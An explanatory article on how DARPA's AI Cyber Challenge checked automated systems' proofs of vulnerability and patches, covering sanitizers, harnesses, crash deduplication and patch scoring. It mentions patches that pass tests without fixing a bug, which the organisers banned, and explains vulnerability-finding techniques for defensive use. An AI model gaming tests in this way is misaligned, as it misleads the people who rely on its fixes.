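# Oracle Design in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and What Its Results Test

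## The competition and how software can confirm a bug

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition for programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced it in August 2023 and ran it with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), its counterpart for medical research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed model access, cloud computing or technical help, and the Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation advised on open source. Seven of 42 entrants advanced from the semifinal in August 2024, and DARPA declared Team Atlanta the winner of the final on 8 August 2025.

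A cyber reasoning system (CRS) finds and patches vulnerabilities entirely on its own. DARPA ran an earlier contest for such systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its own system, contestants in that challenge worked on simplified compiled programs in a controlled testbed. AIxCC moved to the source code of real projects in C and Java and gave every team access to large language models. Real software contains bugs that nobody has noticed yet. The organisers planted bugs, but they also meant to reward systems that found unplanted ones, so they needed a way to recognise bugs they didn't already know about.

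### Timeline, teams and prizes

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set the prizes. Up to seven small businesses would receive $1 million each to help them enter, and the seven best semifinalists would receive $2 million each. The top three teams in the final would receive $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The prizes came to $29.5 million in all. After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that build their technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on.

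Teams submitted their semifinal systems by 15 July 2024. DARPA (2024) reported testing nearly 40 of them on modified versions of five well-known projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. The seven winners had to agree to publish their final systems as open source to collect their money and compete in the final, which has made AIxCC unusually open to study. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), is the fullest analysis. It is based on a reading of all seven code bases and on the organisers' own database of results. Its authors include Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta, which competed, and several staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped to organise the contest.

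The final had three unscored exhibition rounds, which opened on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June 2025, and one scored round, which opened on 26 June. The exhibition rounds gave teams and organisers a chance to find faults in their systems. The table lists the finalists in order of final score, with each team's approach as Zhang and colleagues characterise it.

| Team | Background | System | Approach | Prize in the final |
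|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH | Atlantis | Many independent bug finders and eight patching agents side by side | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | New York security company | Buttercup | Fixed workflows, with language models only where ordinary tools fall short | $3 million |
| Theori | AI and security specialists in the US and South Korea | RoboDuck | Language-model agents that work through a list of suspected bugs | $1.5 million |
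| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Academic | FuzzingBrain | Simple architecture with 23 separate language-model strategies | none |
| Shellphish | Academic | Artiphishell | 53 components, the widest range of techniques | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Academic | BugBuster | Conventional testing and program analysis, with language models in support | none |
| Lacrosse | Industry | Lacrosse | A central task distributor that coordinates several models and testing tools | none |

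### The conditions of the final

The scored round lasted about 143 hours, and teams could not intervene while their systems ran. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their cloud accounts when the round opened. The systems could use the internet only to query approved language models, exchange messages with the competition's server, and fetch what they needed to build and run the software under test. Teams did not know beforehand which projects would appear.

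Each team had $85,000 of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. Submissions made after a system exhausted either budget did not count. Most teams stayed far below both limits. Team Atlanta spent the most, using 87 per cent of its computing budget and 59 per cent of its model credit. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credit.

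Systems competed on challenge projects. Each was a version of a real program that the organisers had packaged, often with their own changes, and sent to every system with a deadline. Zhang and colleagues count 53 of these, of which 48 carried points. (*ATLANTIS* lists 55; the count of 53 is based on the organisers' database.) The 48 came from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest was libexif, a library of 16,000 lines for reading the data attached to photographs, and the largest was the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million. Sixteen of the 48 were full scans, in which a system had twelve hours to look for bugs anywhere in the code. The other 32 were delta scans, which lasted six hours and counted only bugs that one particular change to the code had introduced or exposed.

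The organisers planted 63 bugs across these projects. They wrote most of these by hand, based on past vulnerabilities, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. DARPA also warned teams that they could be disqualified for comparing a challenge with the public version of the same project, which would have revealed the planted code.

### How running a program can confirm a bug

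In software testing, an oracle is an automatic procedure for deciding whether an output is right. In AIxCC, the output was usually a claim that a bug exists or a repair for one, and the oracle checked it by running the program. A small invented example shows how this can work and why it takes some preparation.

Suppose a program stores names in records. The first byte of a record gives the length of the name and the letters follow, so "Ann" takes up four bytes, stored as 3, A, n, n. The parser, the part of the program that reads records, loads each one into a buffer, a block of memory exactly the size of the record. Before reading the letters, it checks that the stated length does not exceed the record's size. This check is off by one because the record's size includes the length byte. A four-byte record has room for only three letters, but the check accepts a length of 4. Given the bytes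 4, A, n, n, the parser reads the three letters and then reads the byte just past the end of the buffer as a fourth.

On an ordinary build of the program, nothing visible happens. Memory usually comes in blocks of round sizes, so the stray byte belongs to the program, and the parser reads it and continues. This is still a bug, and a larger over-read of the same kind can give an attacker data that the program should keep private.

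A sanitizer makes the error visible. It is code that the compiler adds to a program to stop it and print a report when a given kind of error occurs. AddressSanitizer, the usual choice for memory errors in C, marks the memory around each buffer as forbidden and inserts a check before every read and write. If the programmer compiles the same parser with AddressSanitizer and feeds it the same four bytes, the program halts at the stray read and prints the kind of error and the line where it occurred. Team Atlanta points out that sanitizers catch bugs long before the bugs would crash the program on their own.

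Someone still has to find the bytes 4, A, n, n. The standard way is fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs the program on very many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Most modern fuzzers start from a few valid samples, alter them at random, and keep any altered input that reaches code no earlier input had reached. Starting from the valid record for "Ann", a fuzzer would try a 4 in the first position almost at once. Other bugs occur only when the input meets a condition that random changes rarely satisfy, such as having a correct checksum or being a well-formed compressed file. A system that can read the code and work out a suitable input has an advantage in finding those bugs.

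The fuzzer also needs a way to reach the parser. In the finished program, the parser might sit behind a network connection and a login, and sending every trial input by that route would be slow. A harness is a small program that feeds bytes straight into one part of a larger project, here the parser. The harnesses in the final followed the conventions of libFuzzer, a widely used fuzzing tool. Most of the projects already had harnesses because the organisers drew on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. DARPA defined a vulnerability in the final as something that lets an input crash the program through a harness, so a bug in code that no harness reaches could earn no points. The organisers left five of the 53 challenge projects out of the scoring because they had no harness.

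Together, the harness and the sanitizer form an oracle for bugs. Anyone who has the input can run it and see, usually in seconds, whether the sanitizer reports a bug. They don't need to know about the bug in advance, and it doesn't matter whether a fuzzer, a language model or a person produced the input. The organisers could therefore credit a system for finding a zero-day, a vulnerability already in the real project that its maintainers did not know about.

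A crash shows that a bug exists, but a run without one shows only that this input did not trigger this sanitizer. The oracle also misses errors that its sanitizers are not designed to detect. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) lists the tools that the semifinal relied on: AddressSanitizer, two related sanitizers for the Linux kernel, one for the use of uninitialised memory, one for operations that the C language leaves undefined, and Jazzer, which can report, for instance, that an input has made a Java program run a command chosen by the attacker. None of them would detect a hospital system showing one patient's file to another, because the program runs normally while it does so.

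### What a system could submit

In the final a system could earn points with four kinds of submission:

- A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is an input that reproducibly crashes the program through a harness, such as the bytes 4, A, n, n for the invented parser.
- A patch is a change to the source code that removes the bug and leaves the program otherwise working, such as a corrected length check.
- A SARIF assessment is a verdict, correct or incorrect, on a warning that the organisers sent out in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, a standard format for tools that inspect code without running it.
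- A bundle is a statement that a given PoV, patch or SARIF report concern the same bug.

The semifinal had scored only PoVs and patches. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers based the longer list on ordinary events in a software project. A full scan corresponds to a new release, a delta scan to a newly merged change, a SARIF report to an alert from an automatic code checker, and a bundle to the tidy report a maintainer would like to receive. The four kinds of submission differ in how far running the program can verify them. Running a PoV shows whether it crashes the program. For a patch, the organisers could check that the crashes had stopped and that the program still passed its functional tests, which test whether it does what it should. A SARIF assessment is an opinion about a piece of code, and the organisers marked it against an answer they already held.

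### Why the checks had to be automatic

DARPA released its first draft of the scoring rules for public comment in December 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)* (2023) lists four objectives, which DARPA did not describe as ranked. They are automated evaluation, since an automated competition needs automated scoring; having teams work on security rather than on beating the scoring formula; neutrality between technical approaches; and relevance to real-world software.

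It gives no further argument for automation, but the practical reasons are clear. In the final, seven systems submitted work around the clock for six days and could check with the competition's server whether each submission had passed. Human judges would have struggled to keep up, and two judges might well have disagreed about the same patch.

Automation limited what DARPA could reward. In the same draft, DARPA said it wanted to reward patches that human maintainers would be likely to accept, but conceded that this quality is hard to measure objectively. As a proxy, it proposed a 5 per cent bonus for patches that passed linters, programs that check code for style and common mistakes. By April 2024 it had dropped the bonus, saying that teams should concentrate on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The semifinal score included no other measure of whether maintainers would accept a patch.

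The first objective became less strict over time. According to the April 2024 semifinal guide, scoring was to be "primarily automated, with manual review as needed". By 2025, DARPA said the final's scoring was meant to reward systems for their value to open-source maintainers and contributors. As before, automatic checks ran during the round and human reviewers audited the submissions afterwards.

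The contest therefore bears on the verifiability thesis, the claim that AI masters a task sooner the more easily someone can check its outputs. Finding a crashing bug looks like a strong case for the thesis, because an input that may take hours to discover takes seconds to confirm. The question is whether AIxCC tests the thesis or DARPA had already assumed it by choosing tasks that a machine could mark.

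## How a claimed vulnerability was checked

Of the four kinds of submission in the final, a proof of vulnerability (PoV) was the easiest to check by running a program. The organisers still had to decide which build of the program to run, how many times to run it, and whether two different crashes came from the same bug. These choices determined what counted as a finding. The seven competing systems ran their own copies of the check before submitting, but these copies did not always match the original.

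### One proof from submission to verdict

The invented parser from the previous section reads one byte too many when it receives the bytes 4, A, n, n. To earn points for a bug like this in the final, a system had to send the competition's server six items: an identifier for the challenge, the name of the harness, the sanitizer, the fuzzing engine, the processor architecture, and the input itself. The engine was always libFuzzer and the architecture was always x86-64, the usual one for desktop and server computers. The choice of sanitizer mattered because an input that stops one build of a program may run in another without a visible error.

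The server first checked that each submission had all its fields in the right form, which took moments, and issued a tracking identifier if it did. A badly formatted submission did not count against the system that sent it. The server then tried to reproduce the crash in the background, and the competing system could query the status and result at any time. The organisers carried out their audit after the round.

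Every team could reproduce a crash the same way the server did, because each challenge came with tools for building its harnesses with different sanitizers and running them on a given input. For the invented parser, the server would build the harness with AddressSanitizer and run it on the four bytes. AddressSanitizer would stop the program at the stray read, and the server would accept the PoV.

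Running the input takes seconds, but building the program can take much longer. Zhang and colleagues measured build times on a machine with 128 processor cores. One version of Mongoose, a small networking library, took 16 seconds. The slowest version of Wireshark took more than eight minutes, and its harnesses filled about 21 gigabytes of disk. A build can be reused for any number of inputs, so checking one more PoV takes little extra time.

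DARPA required a PoV to reproduce its crash reliably. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers ran each input 100 times by default. If they could not confirm the crash, they rejected the PoV, which lowered the accuracy multiplier, a factor that reduces a system's score on a challenge when many of its submissions are wrong.

The crash also had to show a problem in the project's own code, not just in the harness. Suppose the harness copies its input into a 64-byte buffer before it calls the parser. An input of 100 bytes would then crash the program every time, even though the parser was not at fault. DARPA gave no points for such a crash but did not count it as an error. Running the program can't always show whether the harness or the project is at fault. A harness might pass the wrong length to a function, and the sanitizer would then stop the program inside the project's code. Someone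 has to decide whether the function should have handled the wrong length or the harness should never have sent it. DARPA kept all PoVs open to review after the round, which allowed for such decisions.

In a delta scan, the crash had to be possible only with the change under test in place, though the faulty code could be older. DARPA gave the example of a flaw in a part of the program that is switched off. If the change switches that part on by altering a setting, the flaw becomes reachable and a system can score for it. Confirming that the crash depends on the change takes two runs of the program, one with the change and one without.

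### From a proof of understanding to any crash

DARPA published three versions of the rule, and the final used the third. Each new version required less evidence that a system had identified why the program crashed.

In its December 2023 draft, DARPA wanted each PoV to come with a "proof of understanding" that named the harness, the sanitizer that would catch the bug, and the lines of code that contributed to it. The system would earn points only if the sanitizer it named was the one that stopped the program. The organisers planned to compare the lines of code with their own knowledge of the bug, but not to score them in the semifinal. The draft also limited scoring to some of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws, ranked as most dangerous in 2023.

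The requirement was meant to separate systems that had diagnosed a bug from those that had found it by chance. A fuzzer can trigger a crash without identifying its cause, but under the draft a system would have had to identify at least the type of error before submitting anything.

Trail of Bits, later the runner-up, noted in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* that MITRE's list has separate entries for writing outside a buffer, reading outside a buffer, and operations outside a buffer in general. All three can correctly describe the same bug. If the organisers built a sanitizer for each entry and accepted only one of them, they would reject sound PoVs because a system had picked the wrong label. Trail of Bits recommended coarser categories. DARPA's list for the semifinal partly met this recommendation, because it consisted mostly of existing tools, and AddressSanitizer covers both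 reads and writes outside a buffer.

For the semifinal, DARPA kept the named sanitizer but replaced the lines of code with a commit, which is a recorded change in a project's history. The organisers had rebuilt each project's history as one large initial commit followed by smaller ones that they had written or selected. Only the smaller commits were in scope, and each contained at most one planted bug. A system had to name the commit that introduced the bug it reported, and the bug had to be present in the latest version of the code.

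Planting at most one bug per commit made the organisers' work much easier because the commit identified the bug. Two PoVs that correctly named the same commit therefore concerned the same planted bug. This let the organisers count a system's second PoV for the same bug as an inaccurate submission in the semifinal.

The final no longer used the expected sanitizer and the commit to test understanding. A system still stated which sanitizer to build with, but only so that the server could reproduce the crash. DARPA said explicitly that the crash did not have to come from a sanitizer. According to *Two-year Recap*, an account of the contest by lkmidas, a core member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, the final also counted timeouts and memory exhaustion as crashes. LibFuzzer itself stops a program that runs too long or uses too much memory.

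DARPA's guide for the final gives no reason for dropping the commit requirement, but the new kinds of challenge left little use for it. A delta scan gave the system the relevant change at the start, and a full scan covered the whole code base. A system could still explain its own finding in a SARIF report, which DARPA invited but gave no points for.

The last version was fairer to systems that found real bugs but described them imperfectly. It also accepted bugs that no sanitizer is built to catch, such as endless loops. But a system could now earn full credit for a crash it could not explain, and the organisers lost the label they had used to identify PoVs for the same bug.

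### What the Cyber Grand Challenge demanded

DARPA had asked for stronger proof in its earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. Competing systems attacked programs that their opponents were defending, and in the 2016 final event a crash alone was not enough. LegitBS's technical document on that event, *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE*, describes two ways to prove a vulnerability.

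A Type 1 proof had to demonstrate control of the program's execution. The instruction pointer is a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, that holds the address of the next instruction. The attacking system and the competition's software agreed on values for the instruction pointer and one other register. The attack then had to make the program fail with exactly those values in place. Random corruption would almost never produce both. An attacker who can set the instruction pointer at will can often make the program run instructions of their choice.

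For a Type 2 proof, the attacking system had to steal data by reading a set number of bytes from a range of memory that the competition's software specified. This range, known as the flag page, held secret contents. In *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, written for the people who made the target programs, LegitBS warned that any four consecutive bytes from the page would count, and that a flaw allowing one type of proof might also allow the other.

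MIT Lincoln Laboratory has an archive with traces of such attacks. In round 18, the team Disekt attacked a program run by the team CSDS. The trace shows the program receiving data that overwrote a return address, the location where a program continues after a function ends. When the function ended, the program executed bytes that Disekt had sent, and those bytes made it read from the protected page. This proof involved both control of the program and access to its secrets.

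As written, the invented parser would have earned no points in 2016, because it leaks only one byte, not the required four, and does not let an attacker choose where execution continues. In the 2025 final, it would have earned full credit for a discovery.

The lower standard suited a contest about repair. The maintainer of a library would want to fix the parser whether or not anyone could exploit it, and a PoV helps them start because it reproduces the fault on demand. It was also hard to find one standard for both languages in the final. Java programs do not normally let an input overwrite a return address, so a Type 1 proof has no obvious counterpart for most of the bugs that the organisers planted in Java projects. The lower standard also makes the two contests' totals hard to compare, because proving a vulnerability in 2016 meant carrying out a small attack, while in 2025 it meant making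 a program fail.

### Deciding when two crashes are one bug

A single bug usually has many inputs that trigger it. The parser with the faulty length check also reads too far on 4, B, o, b, and on the three-byte record 3, A, l. If the organisers had scored every crashing input separately, a system could have earned any number of points from one bug, so they needed to group PoVs by the bug behind them.

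DARPA defined a vulnerability as the set of proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) that trigger it, so PoVs in the same set are variants of each other. It built these sets after the round from everything the systems had submitted, together with PoVs that the organisers had written for their planted bugs. Unlike a list of vulnerabilities fixed in advance, this definition could include a bug that nobody had known about before the round.

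DARPA's scoring guide illustrates the result with four imaginary systems. Systems A, B and D submit two PoVs each, and C submits one. The challenge authors add three of their own, labelled CA. The organisers sort the ten PoVs into four vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerability | PoVs in the set | Systems credited with finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-1, B-1, B-2, D-1, CA-1 | A, B, D |
| 2 | A-2, CA-2 | A |
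| 3 | D-2, CA-3 | D |
| 4 | C-1 | C |

The systems submitted seven PoVs and received six credits. B found the same bug twice, so only its later submission counts, and the earlier one does not affect the score. Vulnerability 4 has no PoV from the challenge authors, so it is presumably a zero-day. The organisers could score it only because C submitted C-1.

A patch also had to stop every crash in the set it addressed, so a patch for vulnerability 2 had to stop both A-2 and CA-2 from crashing the program. If the organisers had wrongly grouped A-2 with vulnerability 1, A would have lost one of its two credits, and any team's sound patch for vulnerability 1 would have failed because A-2 would still have crashed the program. If they had wrongly given B-2 its own set, B would have received two credits for one bug.

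DARPA said its grouping method combined crash comparison, "designed-patch deduplication" and other techniques, and it published the full method on GitHub. The AIxCC archive has since released the software that received submissions in the final and the software that computed the scores.

Crash comparison relies mainly on the stack trace, the list of functions in progress when the program stopped. lkmidas refers to the organisers' version as call stack matching. Two inputs that crash the program at the same place through the same sequence of calls probably share a cause. However, one bug can look like several if it corrupts memory, because the program may crash in different functions on different runs, depending on what lies next to the buffer. Two separate bugs in one long function can also look like one, because their traces may be almost the same.

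The patch-based method groups crashes by their cause. The organisers had a repair for each planted bug, so they could apply it, rerun all the crashing inputs, and assign to that bug the ones that no longer crashed. This works well if the repair is narrow. A repair that rejected every oversized file, for instance, would also stop crashes from unrelated bugs that only large files trigger. The organisers had no repair ready for a zero-day, so they must have relied more on crash comparison there.

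The competing systems faced the same problem during the round, without the organisers' repairs. According to the slides of Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, its system, Buttercup, discarded PoVs whose stack traces it had already seen, grouped the rest by similar traces, and merged groups whenever one patch stopped the crashes in both, repeating the process as new PoVs came in. o2lab's *defcon aixcc talk* describes FuzzingBrain's signature, which is made of the crash type and the sequence of function calls. According to Zhang and colleagues, FuzzingBrain and Theori's RoboDuck also asked language models whether two PoVs were duplicates.

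To identify duplicate bugs, the team 42-b3yond-6ug tried the organisers' call stack matching in its system, BugBuster, and then a language-model agent. lkmidas recalls that both methods merged bugs with different causes in the team's tests. The team went back to a cruder rule that compared only crash location and error type, and accepted that it would often miss duplicates. It focused on avoiding duplicate patches, which were penalised. BugBuster tested the patch for one suspected bug on the PoVs of another, and if each patch stopped the other's crashes, it treated the two as one bug and submitted one patch.

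This was a sensible choice under the final rules, though teams had less than three weeks to adjust to them before the scored round. DARPA's revised guide of 6 June 2025 cancelled an earlier ruling under which duplicate PoVs reduced a team's accuracy. A system that submitted two PoVs for one bug now lost at most a little of the reward for speed, because the later submission scored. But a system that mistook two bugs for one and submitted a single PoV lost all credit for one of them. Zhang and colleagues write that the organisers made the change partly because varied PoVs are useful for testing patches.

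Looking back, lkmidas, from one of the competing teams, wrote that the team was still not completely sure how the organisers had grouped and removed duplicates.

### Where the copies of the check went wrong

Submitting unconfirmed crashes would lower a system's accuracy, so all the finalists tested their findings first, and every team had reason to copy the organisers' check as exactly as it could. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison of the seven designs, describes FuzzingBrain and RoboDuck as using language models for the main reasoning and conventional security tools to validate the results. In such a design, a faulty copy of the check can discard valid findings.

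Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted bugs after the contest and compared its results with those of the finalists. The fuzzer solved some bugs that the finalists' systems had missed, mainly because of how those systems had implemented their infrastructure rather than an inability to find such bugs.

One planted bug was a double free in systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux computers. In a double free, a program releases the same block of memory twice. The crashing input runs normally the first time but leaves the program in a state that makes the second run fail. A libFuzzer-style harness can process many inputs without restarting, so the state left by the first run is still there for the second. The organisers' 100 repetitions exposed the bug immediately. Some of the competing systems ran each candidate only once, saw no crash, and discarded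 valid PoVs. Repetition was a realistic test here because systemd runs for months and handles a long series of requests.

In another case, the planted bug was a signed integer overflow in dav1d, a video decoding library. An ordinary integer in C has a largest value, usually 2,147,483,647, and the language does not define what happens when a program adds one to it. On most machines the result is a large negative number, and the program continues. AddressSanitizer does not report this, because no memory access has gone wrong at that point, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks the arithmetic and does. A system that tested only with AddressSanitizer could have produced the crashing input without recognising it. Trail of Bits' Buttercup was the only finalist to deal with this bug successfully.

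The sanitizer field in the submission form determined whether the contest counted a bug, because the same input is a valid PoV with one sanitizer in the field and an inaccurate submission with another.

Some projects did not follow the usual conventions for harnesses. The build of PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files, downloaded its own copy of Jazzer, the Java fuzzing tool, instead of using the one the competing systems had prepared. A challenge based on the image library libavif used FuzzTest, a different framework that starts the fuzzer in its own way. Both differences broke the setup of some competing systems.

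Grouping crashes also caused losses. The organisers planted five bugs in the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, all of them reads beyond a buffer in one long function that parses configuration data. The crashes differ only in line number, so systems that grouped them by function or by general similarity treated the five bugs as one. Zhang and colleagues note that the organisers designed this challenge to test patching and the handling of duplicates. The count of five depends on convention, however, because the same faulty pattern occurs in all five places. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired every instance in one patch, and a maintainer might well have recorded it as one bug.

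Timeouts are harder still to tell apart. AddressSanitizer can identify the line of code that reads outside a buffer, but libFuzzer stops a looping program at an arbitrary moment, so the stack trace shows only where the program was when it stopped. One PDFBox harness, which extracts text from documents, contained four planted timeouts and two cases of memory exhaustion. Once a fuzzer had found the easiest timeout, it kept hitting it and could not reach the others. A system could have repaired the first bug in its own copy and continued, but none of the finalists tried this or attempted to distinguish timeouts more finely, and they found very little through this harness.

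### Crashes, exploits and severity

An accepted PoV shows that a fault exists, which helps maintainers a lot because reports of suspected bugs are often wrong.

The check does not show that an attacker could reach the fault in the finished program. A harness may call an internal function directly, while the finished program calls it only after validating the data. DARPA's rule excluded faults in the harness itself, but a fault in the project counted even if only the harness could trigger it.

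A crash also doesn't show what an attacker would gain. Some buffer overflows let an attacker take over a machine, but a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use memory at address zero, usually only stops the program. That can matter for a server that many people depend on, but hardly matters for a tool that someone runs once on their own files. Timeouts and memory exhaustion are similar, and several of the real bugs that the finalists found in Java projects involved memory exhaustion.

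The bugs planted in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, show how much the accepted crashes could vary in seriousness. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, reviewed them in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). Three of the six were null-pointer dereferences in handlers for network protocols that the organisers had made up. The others were more serious kinds of bug. One copied a header from a web server's response into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, and another let outside data act as a formatting instruction, a well-known way to read or write memory. Stenberg found the bugs straightforward and not deeply hidden, and suspected that many current tools could find them.

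The results qualify that judgement. Zhang and colleagues report that no finalist triggered two of the three null-pointer bugs, and neither did the ordinary fuzzer. To reach these bugs, an input had to pass through cryptographic transformations, in one case encryption followed by a text encoding, and the language models kept getting the calculations wrong. The mistake is obvious to someone reading the faulty lines, but a system has to construct an input that reaches them. The difficulty of producing a PoV is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the bug could do. Two of the hardest planted bugs in curl could probably only crash the program.

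A bug's severity can also be underestimated. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* adapts a remark by the magician Teller to make the point that a vulnerability is sometimes just a bug on which someone has spent an unreasonable amount of time. A small over-read may look harmless until somebody finds a way to repeat it or combine it with another flaw. A crash establishes a bug's minimum severity, and finding the maximum takes further work of the kind the 2016 proofs required.

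The final neither required nor rewarded that work. Every accepted PoV had the same base value, whether it showed an overflow that an attacker might use or a null pointer in an invented protocol. DARPA had also used equal values in the semifinal, and defended them as neutral and as a reflection of how people evaluate vulnerabilities in the real world. Security teams, however, commonly rate the severity of each flaw before deciding which to fix first.

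## How a patch was checked and what the check missed

Running the program can't fully confirm that a patch works, because replayed PoVs cover only known crashes and functional tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. The organisers therefore gathered as many inputs and tests as they could and hid some of them from the competing systems.

### From a submitted patch to a verdict

A system sent its patch as a unified diff, a standard text format that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. It did not have to name the bug it was repairing or have a PoV for it. The check had four steps:

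1. The server applied the patch to the challenge's source code. In a delta scan, it first applied the code change under test.
2. It built the program and the harness.
3. It ran all the functional tests available for the challenge.
4. After the deadline, the organisers replayed the PoVs. A patch repaired a bug only if it stopped every crash in that bug's set of variants, including those from rival teams and from the organisers.

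For the invented parser, a correct patch changes "no greater than" to "less than" in the length check. The patched parser still reads "Ann" correctly and no longer reads too far on the inputs [4, A, n, n], [4, B, o, b] or [3, A, l].

A careless patch might reject every record that begins with 4. It would stop the first two crashes but not the third, so it would fail if any team or the organisers had supplied 3, A, l. It would also reject the valid record 4, A, n, n, a ("Anna"). A functional test with a four-letter name would catch this mistake, but a test with "Ann" would not.

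The functional tests could include the project's own public tests and others the organisers wrote for the challenge. A system was not guaranteed a standard way to run tests, so it could not always tell beforehand whether its patch broke something. For this reason, a patch that built but failed the tests did not lower a system's accuracy. DARPA compared this to ordinary software work, where a developer revises a change after an automatic test fails. A system could query the result and resubmit until the hidden tests passed, without reading them. It could not do the same with other teams' PoVs, because the organisers used those only after the deadline.

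The organisers tested each patch on the original code without the system's other patches, so they could reject a correct patch. If one PoV triggers two bugs in turn, a correct patch for the first lets the program continue to the second, where it still crashes.

### Choosing which patches to credit

One patch can repair several bugs, and a system may send several patches for the same bug. Suppose a system sends three working patches: P repairs bug 1, Q repairs bug 2, and R repairs both. Crediting all three would count the same repairs twice and encourage systems to send overlapping patches. The organisers instead selected a set that repaired as many bugs as possible without surplus patches, so they never credited more patches than there were repaired bugs. They counted the remaining patches as inaccurate submissions.

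The published descriptions differ on whether P and Q or R would get the credit. DARPA's guide gives priority first to specificity, meaning patches that each repair fewer bugs, and then to the smallest set, which favours P and Q. Zhang and colleagues describe a search for the smallest set that uses specificity to choose between patches covering the same bug, which seems to favour R.

Preferring specific patches is a reasonable safeguard, because a patch that repairs several unrelated bugs may do so by rejecting a whole class of input, such as every large file. But sometimes a broad patch is better, as with the five matching bugs in shadowsocks-libev. Zhang and colleagues report that three systems repaired some of these bugs without a PoV for them, although two of the three could write patches only in response to a PoV. A patch written for one instance had fixed the others too.

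If two patches repaired the same bug equally well, the later one counted. A system could therefore replace a patch with a better one, but the earlier patch then counted as inaccurate. Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster tried to avoid this penalty by working out the smallest set of patches before submitting. Artiphishell waited at least an hour before sending a patch, in case a new PoV showed that one patch could replace two.

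### Earlier versions of the check

Under the draft rules of December 2023, a system could patch only bugs it had already found, and it had to name the one it was repairing. To check a patch, the organisers would replay the system's PoVs and a private set of their own. DARPA said it would not use one team's PoVs to assess another team's patches.

The draft also had a graded score for functionality. The organisers would group the tests by the feature they covered and count the features that a patch broke:

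| Features broken | Functionality score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.2 |
| Three or more | 0 |

They would then multiply this by a security score, which was 1 if the patch stopped the crashes and 0 otherwise. A patch that removed the bug but broke one feature would have kept half its value.

By April 2024, DARPA had replaced the scale with a score of 1 or 0, so a patch that failed a single test scored 0. This was closer to a maintainer's standard, since few maintainers would merge a fix that disables a feature. It also made the quality of the tests matter more, because the score no longer distinguished a patch that broke one minor feature from one that broke most of the program.

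The semifinal kept the rule that a system had to find a bug before it could patch it. It also gave less feedback than the final would, since the server reported only whether a patch had applied and built, not whether it had fixed the bug. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers came to see the find-first rule as a flaw because it disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery. In the final, they tested patches on everyone's PoVs. This made the test fairer but also harder, because a patch now had to withstand inputs that the system that wrote it had never seen.

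DARPA warned in both early documents that "generate-and-validate" methods, which write candidate patches and keep the ones that pass the tests, are prone to overfitting, meaning that a patch can pass the tests without fixing the bug. Its countermeasures were a high-quality test suite, test cases withheld from the systems, and additional analysis tools. It also said that in the semifinal it would not measure whether patches introduced new vulnerabilities, but that it might in a later competition. The procedure for the final has no separate step for this either.

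### Bugs known from a single input

How thoroughly the replay tests a patch depends on the PoVs it uses. In DARPA's example from the previous section, a patch for vulnerability 1 must stop five crashes that several parties found independently, but a patch for vulnerability 4 has to stop only one.

If 4, A, n, n were the only known PoV for the parser and the functional tests used only three-letter names, the careless patch that rejects every 4 would pass. The organisers could not have found the mistake with the PoV and tests they had.

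The organisers had written PoVs for the bugs they planted, and could add functional tests for the code they had changed. For a zero-day, they had only what the systems submitted. All seven systems filtered out duplicates before submitting, so a zero-day that only one system found would usually come with one PoV.

DARPA had acknowledged part of this problem in the semifinal guide, explaining that it could not score functionality equally well during the event for bugs it had not introduced and would evaluate patches for them afterwards. In the final, the automatic check applied to both kinds of bug, with reviews after the round. The check was therefore weakest for zero-day patches, which mattered most to real users because only the zero-days existed in the software people were running.

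The check could also fail a good patch. A patch that repaired no known vulnerability counted as inaccurate, and a vulnerability was known only if somebody had submitted a PoV for it. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse sometimes wrote patches for suspected bugs that they could not trigger. If such a bug was real but no team had triggered it, a correct patch lowered the system's accuracy.

### Rules against fake repairs

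Some changes stop a crash without repairing anything, and DARPA banned three kinds. A patch could not change code outside the project's target language, remove the bug by altering the harness, or pass the functional tests by altering the tests. A program can check much of this from the list of files a patch changes.

Other rules require judgement. Under the heading "No Superman Defenses", DARPA prohibited unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example was a patch that prevents a double free by deleting every call that releases memory. Such a patch would probably pass most functional tests, because a program that never releases memory works normally for a while, but a server running for months would eventually run out of memory and stop.

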